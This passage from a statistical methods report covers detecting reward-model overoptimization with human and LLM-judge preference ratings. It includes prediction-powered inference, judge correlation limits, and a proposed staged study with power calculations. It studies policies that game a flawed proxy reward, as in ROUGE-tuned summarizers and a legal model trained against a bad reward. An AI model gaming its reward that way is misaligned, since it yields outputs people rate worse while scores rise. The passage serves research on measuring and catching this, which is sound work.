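2. People compare another 500 pairs, chosen at random from the same source, and prefer the optimized policy in 67%.
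3. The judge also compares those 500 pairs and picks the optimized policy in 61%.
4. On the shared pairs, the human win rate is 6 points above the judge's, so the researchers add 6 points to the 58% and get 64%.

If the judge is biased, the same bias affects steps 1 and 3 and cancels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) and showed that its confidence intervals are valid without assumptions about the model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the estimate, so researchers should not tune the judge's prompt on the same 500 human verdicts.

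The same estimate can also be written as the human win rate plus an adjustment, 67 + (58 − 61) = 64. In this form it is a control variate, an older technique for reducing noise in simulations. According to the judge, the 500 pairs happened to favour the optimized policy by 3 points more than usual, so the human figure is probably somewhat high too. The size of the adjustment should depend on how closely the judge tracks people:

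estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the extra pairs − judge's average on the shared pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. *PPI++* (2023) describes a version that chooses λ automatically. In the example, a λ of 0.4 would give 65.8%.

A full adjustment (λ = 1) can make the estimate worse. When people and the judge each favor the two policies about equally often, the difference between their verdicts has a variance equal to their rate of disagreement, while a human verdict alone has a variance of 0.25. A judge that agrees with people less than 75% of the time therefore adds noise.

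With the best λ, n human judgments and N extra pairs, the variance is

(variance of one human judgment / n) × (1 − r² × N/(N + n))

where r is the correlation between individual human and model verdicts. When N is much larger than n, the n human judgments are worth about n/(1 − r²). The table gives calculated values.

| r | Agreement rate, if verdicts split evenly | Value of 1,000 human judgments | Human judgments saved |
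|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 1,100 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1,330 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 1,960 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5,260 | 81% |

A correlation of 0.5 thus multiplies the effective sample by 1.33, and 0.7 nearly doubles it. These gains require the judge to score many extra pairs that people did not rate. At r = 0.7, the multiplier is 1.32 with one extra pair per human judgment and 1.80 with ten. There is no gain if the judge scores only the pairs that people rated.

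### Limits on the gain

No judge can predict the random part of a rater's verdict. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, give the gain as

(1 + γ)/(1 − ρ² + γ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the automatic score and the average verdict of many raters, and γ is the variance due to rater noise divided by the true variance between items. Even a perfect automatic score (ρ = 1) gives a gain of only (1 + γ)/γ.

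For pairwise judgments, the agreement rate between raters limits how well a judge's verdicts can correlate with a rater's. If two raters agree on a share A of pairs, and their verdicts split about evenly between the two options overall, those verdicts have a correlation of 2A − 1. This is the share of the variance that comes from the pair rather than the rater, so the judge's squared correlation with a rater, r², cannot exceed it. At the agreement rates of 60–75% that Coste and colleagues consider typical, a perfect judge would multiply the effective sample by 1.25 to 2. Even at 75% agreement, no judge could achieve a correlation above about 0.7.

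Making the human task less noisy raises this limit. When Chaganty and colleagues had raters correct summaries and measured the amount of editing, instead of asking for ratings of overall quality, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. That raises the largest possible gain from 2 to 3.8, but the price per summary also rose from about $0.15 to $0.40, and the amount of editing is not quite the same as quality.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that r² is at most one half, and that no unbiased method can more than double the effective sample, if the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. The proof assumes that both scores are binary and that researchers choose the labelled items uniformly at random. The limit can be higher when judging a response is much easier than producing it.

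This theorem is less relevant to an overoptimization curve than the paper's subtitle, *LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data*, suggests. In a pairwise study, the evaluated model's score is its win rate, which is 65% at the peak of the running example. The theorem therefore covers only judges that agree with people 65% of the time or less there. Disagreement among raters is the more general obstacle.

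Dorner and colleagues also show that a high agreement rate does not guarantee any savings. Suppose people and the judge each prefer the optimized policy in 95% of pairs, but their verdicts are independent. They agree on 90.5% of pairs, but the judge saves nothing because r is zero.

### Savings on human data

| Study | Judge | Human data | Multiplier on the effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaganty and colleagues | Word-overlap and similarity metrics | Ratings of summaries and answers | 1.08 to 1.15 |
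| Boyeau and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Chatbot Arena votes | 1.20 to 1.25 |
| Boyeau and colleagues | Several language models | Chatbot Arena votes | 1.20 to 1.35 |
| Dorner and colleagues | GPT-4 | Expert preferences in MT-Bench | Below 2 (upper bound) |
| Xu and Sun | GPT-5.2 | Chatbot Arena votes | About 1.16 (calculated here from agreement) |

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, provide the most relevant measurement. They took about 16,000 votes comparing 20 language models, hid most of them, and estimated the models' strengths from the remaining votes and the model judge's verdicts. A multiplier of 1.20 to 1.35 on the effective sample size means researchers could do without 17% to 26% of the human judgments.

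The MT-Bench figure is an upper bound that Dorner and colleagues calculated from the correlation between GPT-4's and experts' verdicts. It came close to 2 for some of the six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the bound with binary scores exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker LLaMA-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final answers helped a little.

Stronger models have not obviously removed the problem. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences from Chatbot Arena. If its errors are balanced, r is about 0.37 and the multiplier is about 1.16. With λ = 1, using the same judge would require 27% more human judgments. The 1.16 is not directly comparable with Boyeau and colleagues' measurements, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is a worse judge than GPT-4o-mini.

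Xu and Sun propose using the judge only where its verdicts are informative. Suppose r is 0.5 on half of the prompts but −0.5 on the other half, perhaps because the judge scores long answers higher where people prefer short ones. Over all prompts r is zero, so the judge saves nothing. Using it only on the first half would save 12.5% of the human judgments, and also using it on the second half, with a separate negative weight, would save 25%. Either way, researchers need human judgments to learn which prompts belong in which half.

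### Why savings may shrink past the peak

All of these correlations come from ordinary responses. Choi and colleagues point out that a proxy's overall correlation with human ratings does not describe the high-scoring responses that optimization favours, and the same is true of a judge's correlation. Chaganty and colleagues found that correlations varied considerably between systems. They also describe summarization systems that developers had tuned to ROUGE until the output scored as well as human-written summaries, although human ratings had hardly improved.

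The problem is worse if the judge and the proxy share errors. Suppose both overrate long answers, so that the judge picks the response chosen from 60,000 draws in 95% of pairs, while people prefer it in 60%. Binary verdicts with averages this far apart cannot have a correlation above 0.28, so the multiplier is at most 1.09. A judge that outputs a confidence score might do somewhat better.

A model judge can look adequate in advance and still miss overoptimization. Dubois and colleagues report that the single GPT-4 prompt that missed the decline in AlpacaFarm (section 2) agreed with people 65% of the time, while people agreed with each other 66% of the time.

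Nobody seems to have measured how the correlation between judges and people changes along an overoptimization curve. A study that uses a judge would collect the necessary data anyway. With 500 pairs rated by both at a checkpoint, the standard error of the correlation would be about 0.04. Choosing a judge from a different model family than the proxy might reduce the errors they share, but would not rule them out.

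#### The price of extra pairs

Even if the judge's verdicts are nearly free, generating the responses it compares costs money. An extra pair of responses is worth generating only if it costs less than r²/(1 − r²) times as much as a human judgment. At r = 0.37, that limit is about $0.05 per pair when a human judgment costs $0.33, and $0.78 when an expert judgment costs $5. The table uses the response costs from section 3, with a new prompt for each pair, and treats the judge's verdicts as free.

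| Draws | Cost of an extra pair | Total saved at $0.33 per judgment | Total saved at $5 per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | $0.016 | 2% | 10% |
| 1,000 | $0.11 | None | 5% |
| 60,000 | $6.70 | None | None |

For best-of-n, the savings therefore vanish at the distant checkpoints even if the correlation stays the same. Reinforcement learning checkpoints don't have this problem, because each response takes only one draw.

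Dorner and colleagues and Boyeau and colleagues both mention that crowd workers can also serve as the judge, with experts as the standard. If crowd workers agree with experts 77% of the time, as labellers did with researchers in the summarization study, r is about 0.54. At $0.33 per crowd judgment and $5 per expert judgment, the best mixture would cost only about 4% less than using experts alone, even if the responses were free.

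### Why each checkpoint needs its own correction

Subtracting the judge's bias measured at one checkpoint may not correct its scores at others. Boyeau and colleagues warn that the correction method loses its guarantees when the labelled items don't represent the rest, and responses from one checkpoint don't represent those from another.

The next table shows the effect in the running example for two hypothetical judges. The first agrees with people 68% of the time at both checkpoints, with balanced errors. The second overrates the optimized policy by 3 points per unit of d.

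| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's win rate at 147 draws (true rate 65.0%) | 55.5% | 71.0% |
| Correction measured there | +9.5 points | −6.0 points |
| Judge's win rate at 60,000 draws | 53.6% | 69.4% |
| Estimate after reusing the correction | 63.1% | 63.4% |
| True win rate at 60,000 draws | 59.9% | 59.9% |

Reusing the correction hides more than 60% of the decline in both cases, and collecting more human judgments at 147 draws would not help. The first judge is equally accurate at 147 and 60,000 draws, but its errors shift every win rate toward 50%, and the shift is larger for win rates farther from 50%.

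A correction that assumes the bias grows in proportion to d would be exactly right for the second judge. For the first judge, it would give 68.7% at 60,000 draws, turning the decline into a rise. Researchers need human ratings at more than one distance to tell which judge they have.

Medical researchers use another correction for imperfect tests, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It needs the judge's accuracy on pairs where people prefer the optimized policy (q₁) and on pairs where they prefer the other one (q₀):

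win rate = (judge's win rate + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This method would correct the first judge at every checkpoint, because that judge's two accuracies stay the same. It fails if the accuracies change with optimization, as they probably would if the judge and the proxy shared errors. The method is also very noisy when the judge is weak. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that it has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference. If researchers measured the first judge's accuracies from scratch at one checkpoint, the method would need about seven times as many human judgments as ignoring the judge.

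Correcting each checkpoint separately avoids these assumptions, but people must then rate a random sample from every checkpoint. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for rankings of language models. When human preferences are noisy and a study gradually stops collecting human judgments for a pair of models, its estimate of that pair's win rate cannot improve at the usual rate, even with a fixed external judge.

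Separate corrections for each checkpoint also limit the total savings. Suppose r is 0.5 at 147 draws and 0.2 at 60,000, and researchers compare both checkpoints with the starting policy. The best split assigns human judgments in proportion to √(1 − r²), which gives the 60,000-draw checkpoint about 13% more. With unlimited free model scores, detecting the decline would take about 3,200 human judgments instead of 3,800. Having people compare the two checkpoints directly would take about 1,000 without a model judge.

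## What would an affordable test of the synthetic scaling laws look like?

An affordable test would start with the cheapest claim and move to a more expensive one only if the first holds. The study described here is a proposal. Nobody seems to have run it, and its sample sizes and prices are calculations for hypothetical curves. It has four stages, each testing one claim:

1. Quality, as people judge it, falls after heavy optimization.
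2. The human curve peaks close to where the synthetic curve does.
3. After one rescaling, the synthetic curve predicts the human win rates.
4. The coefficients change with reward model size as they do in the synthetic experiments.

### Matched experiments and a frozen prediction

The test would start with a synthetic experiment that matches the planned human one, using the same starting policy, prompts, reward model size and training pairs. A gold model would label the pairs and later score the optimized responses in the synthetic experiment, while one pool of people would do both in the human experiment. The synthetic labels should contain about as much disagreement as the human ones. If they contain less, the human-trained proxy will be weaker, and its curve may peak earlier for that reason alone.

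The human version needs its own training labels. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of any size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Collecting 5,000 labels would cost about $1,650 at the crowd price from section 3 ($0.33 per label) and $25,000 at the expert price ($5 per label). The budgets below exclude this cost.

Before collecting any ratings of optimized responses, the researchers publish a dated copy of the synthetic curve, the checkpoints they will compare, the error they will tolerate and the analysis code. This stops them from choosing the best-fitting peak or formula after they see the ratings. A correct forecast is stronger evidence than a close fit found afterwards, such as the one by Raychev and colleagues (section 5).

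Freezing the prediction in advance also reduces the number of judgments needed, because researchers can go straight to the comparisons that could show it to be wrong instead of searching for the peak. The prediction should state its range.

### Starting with a weak proxy

In the running example, showing the decline takes about 1,000 direct judgments and 60,000 draws per prompt. With a deliberately weak proxy, the decline is larger and appears with fewer draws. Suppose the weak proxy has the same initial slope (a = 0.15) but twice the curvature (b = 0.075). The win rate over the starting policy then peaks at 57.5% with about six draws and falls to 42.0% with 1,024. Detecting that 15.5-point fall takes about 110 direct judgments.

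Researchers could weaken the proxy by making it smaller or training it on less data. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, however they reached it. A small policy may also help. In the synthetic experiments, the 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, so its improvement would be harder to detect.

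*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows that a bad reward can have a clear effect. It tested a legal reasoning model on 320 examples before and after training against a flawed reward. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers changing from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The decline was much less clear across three early checkpoints, each tested on 84 examples. Accuracy went from 50% to 44% to 33%, and the first drop is only 0.8 standard errors if the samples are treated as independent. The study graded answers against an answer key, so it provides no evidence about human raters.

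Using a weak proxy makes the results less general. Its scaling law may not hold for stronger proxies, and a proxy close to chance may not follow the synthetic trend at all (section 5). A weak proxy's errors also tend to be easy to see, whereas a strong proxy's remaining errors may be ones its labellers share, such as a liking for confident answers, which raters would miss. A decline with a weak proxy therefore shows that the method works, but a developer with a strong proxy would still need to repeat the study.

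### The stages and their budgets

The table gives the comparisons for the weak proxy and the calculated budgets for both proxies. The lower price is for crowd workers and the higher one for experts, and both include the computing costs from section 3.

| Stage | Comparisons for the weak proxy | Weak proxy | Running-example proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decline | 6 draws against the starting policy; 6 against 1,024 | 580 judgments, $200 to $2,900 | 1,140 judgments, $2,900 to $10,800 |
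| 2. Peak | Starting policy against 147 draws; 6 against 147 | 950 judgments, $330 to $4,800 | 1,260 judgments, $430 to $6,300 |
| 3. Curve | 2, 6, 16, 147 and 1,024 draws, each against the starting policy | 6,500 judgments, $2,300 to $33,000 | 16,500 judgments, $14,000 to $100,000 |
| 4. Trend with size | The two Stage 3 curves against each other | No new judgments | No new judgments |

The judgment counts in Stages 1 and 3 are based on a new prompt for each judgment. The prices at 60,000 draws are based on several ratings per prompt (section 3), which requires more judgments than the table shows. Stage 2 reuses the responses from Stage 1.

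#### Stage 1: three policies

The first stage compares the policy at the predicted peak with the starting policy and with one far past the peak. For the weak proxy, the predicted peak is at six draws. About 470 judgments should show that this policy beats the starting policy, and 110 should show that it beats the policy with 1,024 draws. For the running example, the predicted peak is at 147 draws, and the policy far past it uses 60,000.

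This stage doesn't depend on the predicted peak being exactly right, because if raters prefer the nearer checkpoint to the farther one, quality fell somewhere between them.

#### Stage 2: is the peak close enough?

A frozen curve predicts a peak and also pairs of checkpoints that should tie. For the weak proxy, raters should choose the starting policy and 147 draws equally often, because the curve returns to its starting height at twice the peak's distance from the starting policy. If raters clearly prefer 147 draws, the human peak is farther from the starting policy than predicted, and if they clearly prefer the starting policy, the peak is closer.

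Failing to find a difference would not show that the two policies perform equally well. Raychev and colleagues used a second model judge to compare outputs from their two training methods. It chose one method's output in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 41.7% to 63.1%). That interval includes both no difference and a win rate 13 points above 50%, and they call the result inconclusive. Lee likewise recommends reporting such a comparison as underpowered.

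An equivalence test asks the opposite question. The researchers state a tolerance in advance and claim a tie only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within it. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each edge. If the true win rate is exactly 50%, the number of judgments for 90% power is about

n = 2.7/tolerance²

With a tolerance of 7.5 points, the test needs about 480 judgments. On the frozen curve, 7.5 points correspond to an error of 0.25 in d, so the test would place the human peak between about 4 and 12 draws. A developer who stopped at the predicted peak would then lose at most about 6% of the possible gain. If the true win rate were 52% instead of an even 50%, the test would need about 710 judgments.

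A flat curve would also produce a tie, so this stage includes a second comparison, 6 draws against 147, to rule that out. In the running example, the first comparison is 4 draws against 60,000, with a tolerance of 8.9 points, and the second is 147 against 4.

Rater bias can be mistaken for a shifted peak. The bias of 0.03 per unit of d from section 6 would add 6 points to the win rate at 147 draws. That is most of the tolerance, so this stage needs the rater controls described in section 6.

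#### Stage 3: one rescaling

Gold scores and human preferences have different units, so the synthetic curve cannot predict human win rates directly. The researchers first convert the gold scores to win rates, as section 4 recommends, and then multiply all the predicted margins by a single factor fitted to the human ratings. This factor can change the curve's height, but not where the curve peaks or returns to 50%.

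They then test whether the remaining error at each of the five checkpoints is within the tolerance. For the weak proxy, a tolerance of 5 points requires about 1,300 judgments per checkpoint. The running example has checkpoints at 4, 16, 147, 1,024 and 60,000 draws, and a tolerance of 3 points requires about 3,300 judgments at each. With these sample sizes, a perfect prediction has about a 90% chance of passing at all five checkpoints.

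The tolerance has to be small compared with the decline. Suppose the human curve were the plateau from section 4, which never falls. After rescaling, the running example's curve would differ from it by at most 4.0 points. Researchers using a tolerance of 5 points could therefore conclude that the synthetic curve had transferred, even though its main feature, the decline, was missing from the human curve.

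#### Stage 4: the smallest and largest reward models

The last stage compares the curvature b for the smallest and largest reward models. If the weak proxy is the smallest and the running example's proxy is the largest, the frozen prediction is that b halves, from 0.075 to 0.0375. The Stage 3 ratings would give a standard error of about 0.008 on the difference, small enough to detect it without further judgments.

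Two sizes cannot show whether the trend is logarithmic (section 5), and there are too few ratings for an equivalence test of the predicted difference. With a tolerance of half that difference, the test would pass only about 52% of the time even if the prediction were exactly right.

#### What each result would mean

| Stage | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The middle policy beats both others | Quality rises and then falls for this proxy |
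| 1 | It beats the starting policy, but the other comparison is unclear | The fall is smaller than planned for, or absent |
| 1 | The farthest policy beats it | The predicted peak is too early |
| 2 | The interval is within the tolerance, and the middle policy wins | The synthetic peak is a usable guide to stopping |
| 2 | The interval is entirely outside | The peaks differ by more than the tolerance |
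| 2 | The interval crosses the edge | Undecided |
| 3 | All five errors are within the tolerance | The curve transfers for this proxy over this range |
| 3 | At least one interval is entirely outside | The curve needs more than a change of units |
| 4 | b is clearly smaller for the large reward model | The direction of the trend transfers |
| 4 | The difference is unclear | Undecided, because the estimates of b are noisy |

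### Variation between training runs

Two reward models trained with the same settings but different random seeds will make somewhat different errors, and so will two policies trained by reinforcement learning. Adding raters gives a more precise measurement of a particular model, but it doesn't show whether a model trained with another seed would behave the same way.

Suppose the fall in the running example between 147 and 60,000 draws averages 5.1 points but varies from one reward model to another with a standard deviation of 2 points. With K reward models and N judgments in total, the standard error of the average fall is

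√(0.02²/K + 0.25/N)

| Reward models | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible |
| 2 | 5,600 |
| 3 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 1,200 |

With one reward model, even unlimited judgments would give only 72% power. These figures hold only if the spread between models is known. If the researchers had to estimate it from three models, the average fall would have to be at least 4.3 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to be statistically significant.

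Stage 1 can avoid this problem by claiming only that quality fell for one particular reward model. Stage 4 makes claims about reward models of a given size, so it needs several of each size. If b varies by 20% between seeds, one reward model of each size would give at most 61% power to detect that b halves, however many people rated the responses. Dividing the Stage 3 judgments among four reward models of each size would give 90% power. If the variation between seeds has to be estimated, reaching 90% would take about six of each size.

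Extra reward models take fairly little compute for best-of-n, because they can all rank the same pool of draws and the policy has to generate each pool only once. Retraining on the same labels still misses the variation that a fresh set of labels would add. The synthetic experiment can give a first estimate of how much the curves vary across seeds before anyone pays a rater, because the gold model can score the curves for many seeds.

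For reinforcement learning, each seed requires a new training run. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so checkpoints saved at equal intervals within a run are about equally spaced in d. They also found that adding a penalty had the same effect on gold scores as stopping early. If that holds for human ratings, researchers could measure the whole curve from one unpenalized run and use the remaining compute for more seeds.

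Published intervals often omit this variation. Raychev and colleagues computed confidence intervals by resampling their stored comparisons, and they note that these intervals don't cover new seeds or retraining. Choi and colleagues repeated their training experiment with three seeds, which is enough to reveal a large spread but too few to measure a small one.

### Simulating the study before running it

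The sample sizes above come from formulas that treat most sources of error separately. A simulation can combine them and test the actual analysis code:

1. Draw a true curve. Some should follow the frozen prediction, some should peak elsewhere, and some should level off without falling. Add a random deviation for each training run.
2. Draw the prompts, each with its own effect on the preference between two policies.
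3. Draw the raters, including their overall leanings, their taste for long answers and how often they guess.
4. Draw the drift, such as a gradual change in the weight that raters give to length.
5. Assign raters to comparisons exactly as the study would, and simulate each judgment.
6. Run the frozen analysis on the simulated judgments, including any rule for stopping early.
7. Record whether it detected a decline, whether its intervals contained the true values, and what the study cost.
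8. Return to the first step and repeat several thousand times.

One suitable model for step 5 is

log-odds of preferring A = quality difference + run effect + prompt effect + rater effect + λ(t) × length difference

where λ(t) is the weight on length at time t.

Power is the share of simulated studies that detect a real decline. The false-positive rate is the share that detect a decline when the true curve levels off, and it may be too high even in a plan with high power. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, which should be about 95% for a 95% interval. Coverage will be lower if there are too few prompts or raters, or if the analysis ignores them. With 10,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 90% has a simulation error of 0.3 percentage points.

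The inputs should span a range, because a small pilot cannot estimate them precisely. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments, and gives an example where a 56% win rate from 50 judgments implies a study of about 731. But the 95% interval for that pilot runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true win rate were 70%, the study would need only about 70 judgments. The interval also includes 50%, which would mean no difference.

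### What dose-finding trials can teach

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they choose the dose of a new drug. They have noisy patient responses at a few doses and don't know the shape of the curve relating dose to response. *Combining Multiple Comparisons and Modeling Techniques in Dose-Response Studies* (Bretz, Pinheiro and Branson, 2005) proposed a method now called MCP-Mod, short for "multiple comparison procedure" and "modelling".

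Before the trial, the researchers list several plausible shapes for the curve, such as a straight line, a plateau and a rise followed by a fall. For each shape they work out a contrast, a weighted sum of the average responses that is most sensitive to that shape. If every dose is measured equally precisely, the weight for dose i is simply

c_i = g_i − average of g

where g_i is the height of the candidate curve at that dose. Doses where the curve is high get positive weights and those where it is low get negative ones.

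After the trial, the researchers divide each contrast by its standard error and take the largest result. If it exceeds a threshold that allows for the number of shapes tried, they conclude that response depends on dose. They then fit the shapes whose results exceeded the threshold, choose the best one or average several, and use the fitted curve or average to estimate the dose they want.

*Model-based dose finding under model uncertainty using general parametric models* (Pinheiro, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2013) extended MCP-Mod to yes-or-no outcomes, so it can be used with pairwise judgments. The analysis needs only an estimate for each dose and the variances and covariances of those estimates, so it can account for correlations caused by shared prompts and raters. The US Food and Drug Administration (2016) judged MCP-Mod fit for purpose in exploratory dose-finding studies.

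#### What carries over

The candidate shapes have to stay fixed. Pinheiro and colleagues warn that revising the guesses behind them with the trial's own data would seriously inflate the false-positive rate. A shape with a peak, for example, requires a guess about where the peak is, which the frozen synthetic curve can supply in an overoptimization study.

The list of shapes should also be varied. In simulations that the FDA reviewed, power was 14 percentage points lower when the true shape was missing from the list. In a separate simulation by the FDA's reviewer, MCP-Mod detected a signal more than 90% of the time when the curve rose and fell, compared with 68% for a test that assumed a steady rise.

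The reviewer also found that three well-chosen doses gave about 10 points more power than nine doses with the same total number of patients. But choosing those three requires knowing the curve in advance, so the reviewer still recommends exploring a wide range of doses. This supports starting with three policies when a synthetic prediction is available, then adding checkpoints in Stage 3 to check the shape of the curve.

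*Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) describes tests that control false positives even when responses drift over time. The tests compare the observed result with the results that other random assignments of patients to doses would have given. In a rating study, the analysis would repeatedly reshuffle which comparison each rater received, following the original assignment rules. Like random ordering (section 6), this can't remove a bias that favours heavily optimized responses.

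#### What does not carry over

MCP-Mod's first step tests only whether the curve is flat. In the running example, the contrasts for the true curve and for the plateau that never declines have a correlation of 0.94 across the starting policy and the five Stage 3 checkpoints. A plateau would therefore usually pass the test for a rise and fall, so the direct comparison in Stage 1 is still necessary.

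A significant contrast does not justify a claim about an individual dose either. *Closed MCP‐Mod for Pairwise Comparisons of Several Doses With a Control* (Koenig, Krasnozhon and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of MCP-Mod that allows such claims while controlling the error rate. Researchers would need this version or a separate planned test to claim that a particular checkpoint beats the starting policy.

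Designers of drug trials can also draw on much more experience. The FDA review cites an analysis of 33 drugs in which one family of curves adequately described 32 of them. There are too few human-rated overoptimization curves to justify assuming that one family would describe them as well.

### Stopping early without extra false positives

Stopping raters early costs little, so researchers will want to end a comparison as soon as the answer is clear. But checking an ordinary significance test repeatedly as ratings come in makes false positives more common. If two policies are equally good and researchers check at five equally spaced points, at least one check will be significant at the 5% level about 14% of the time. If they keep collecting ratings and checking indefinitely, they will eventually get a false positive.

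A group sequential design fixes the number of checks in advance and sets a higher threshold for the early ones, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. With three equally spaced checks, the O'Brien–Fleming rule stops the study if the win rate is more than 3.47, 2.45 or 2.00 standard errors from 50% at the first, second or third check, respectively. In the running example, comparing 147 with 60,000 draws would take at most about 1,040 judgments, and about 820 on average if the fall is as large as predicted, compared with 1,020 for the fixed design.

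The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, can stop after any judgment. It tracks the ratio of the judgments' probability under the predicted win rate to their probability under an even split, and stops when that ratio becomes very large or very small. For the same comparison, it would need about 580 judgments on average if the prediction is right and about 410 if the policies are equally good. But it has no fixed maximum number of judgments, and the simple version assumes they are independent. With several ratings per prompt, group sequential checks that use suitable standard errors are safer.

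Early stopping suits Stage 1, where the researchers mainly want to know which policy is better. It tends to exaggerate the difference, because studies stop early when chance has made the difference look large. Stages 2 and 3 need accurate estimates, so they should keep a fixed sample size.

If the researchers test the claims in the fixed order of the stages and stop at the first one that fails, they can test each at the 5% level and still keep the chance of making any false claim to at most 5%. They can examine later claims after a failure, but should label those results as exploratory. Running separate sequences for the weak and strong proxies would create a second chance of a false claim, so the frozen plan should either divide the 5% between them or put the strong proxy's tests after the weak proxy's.
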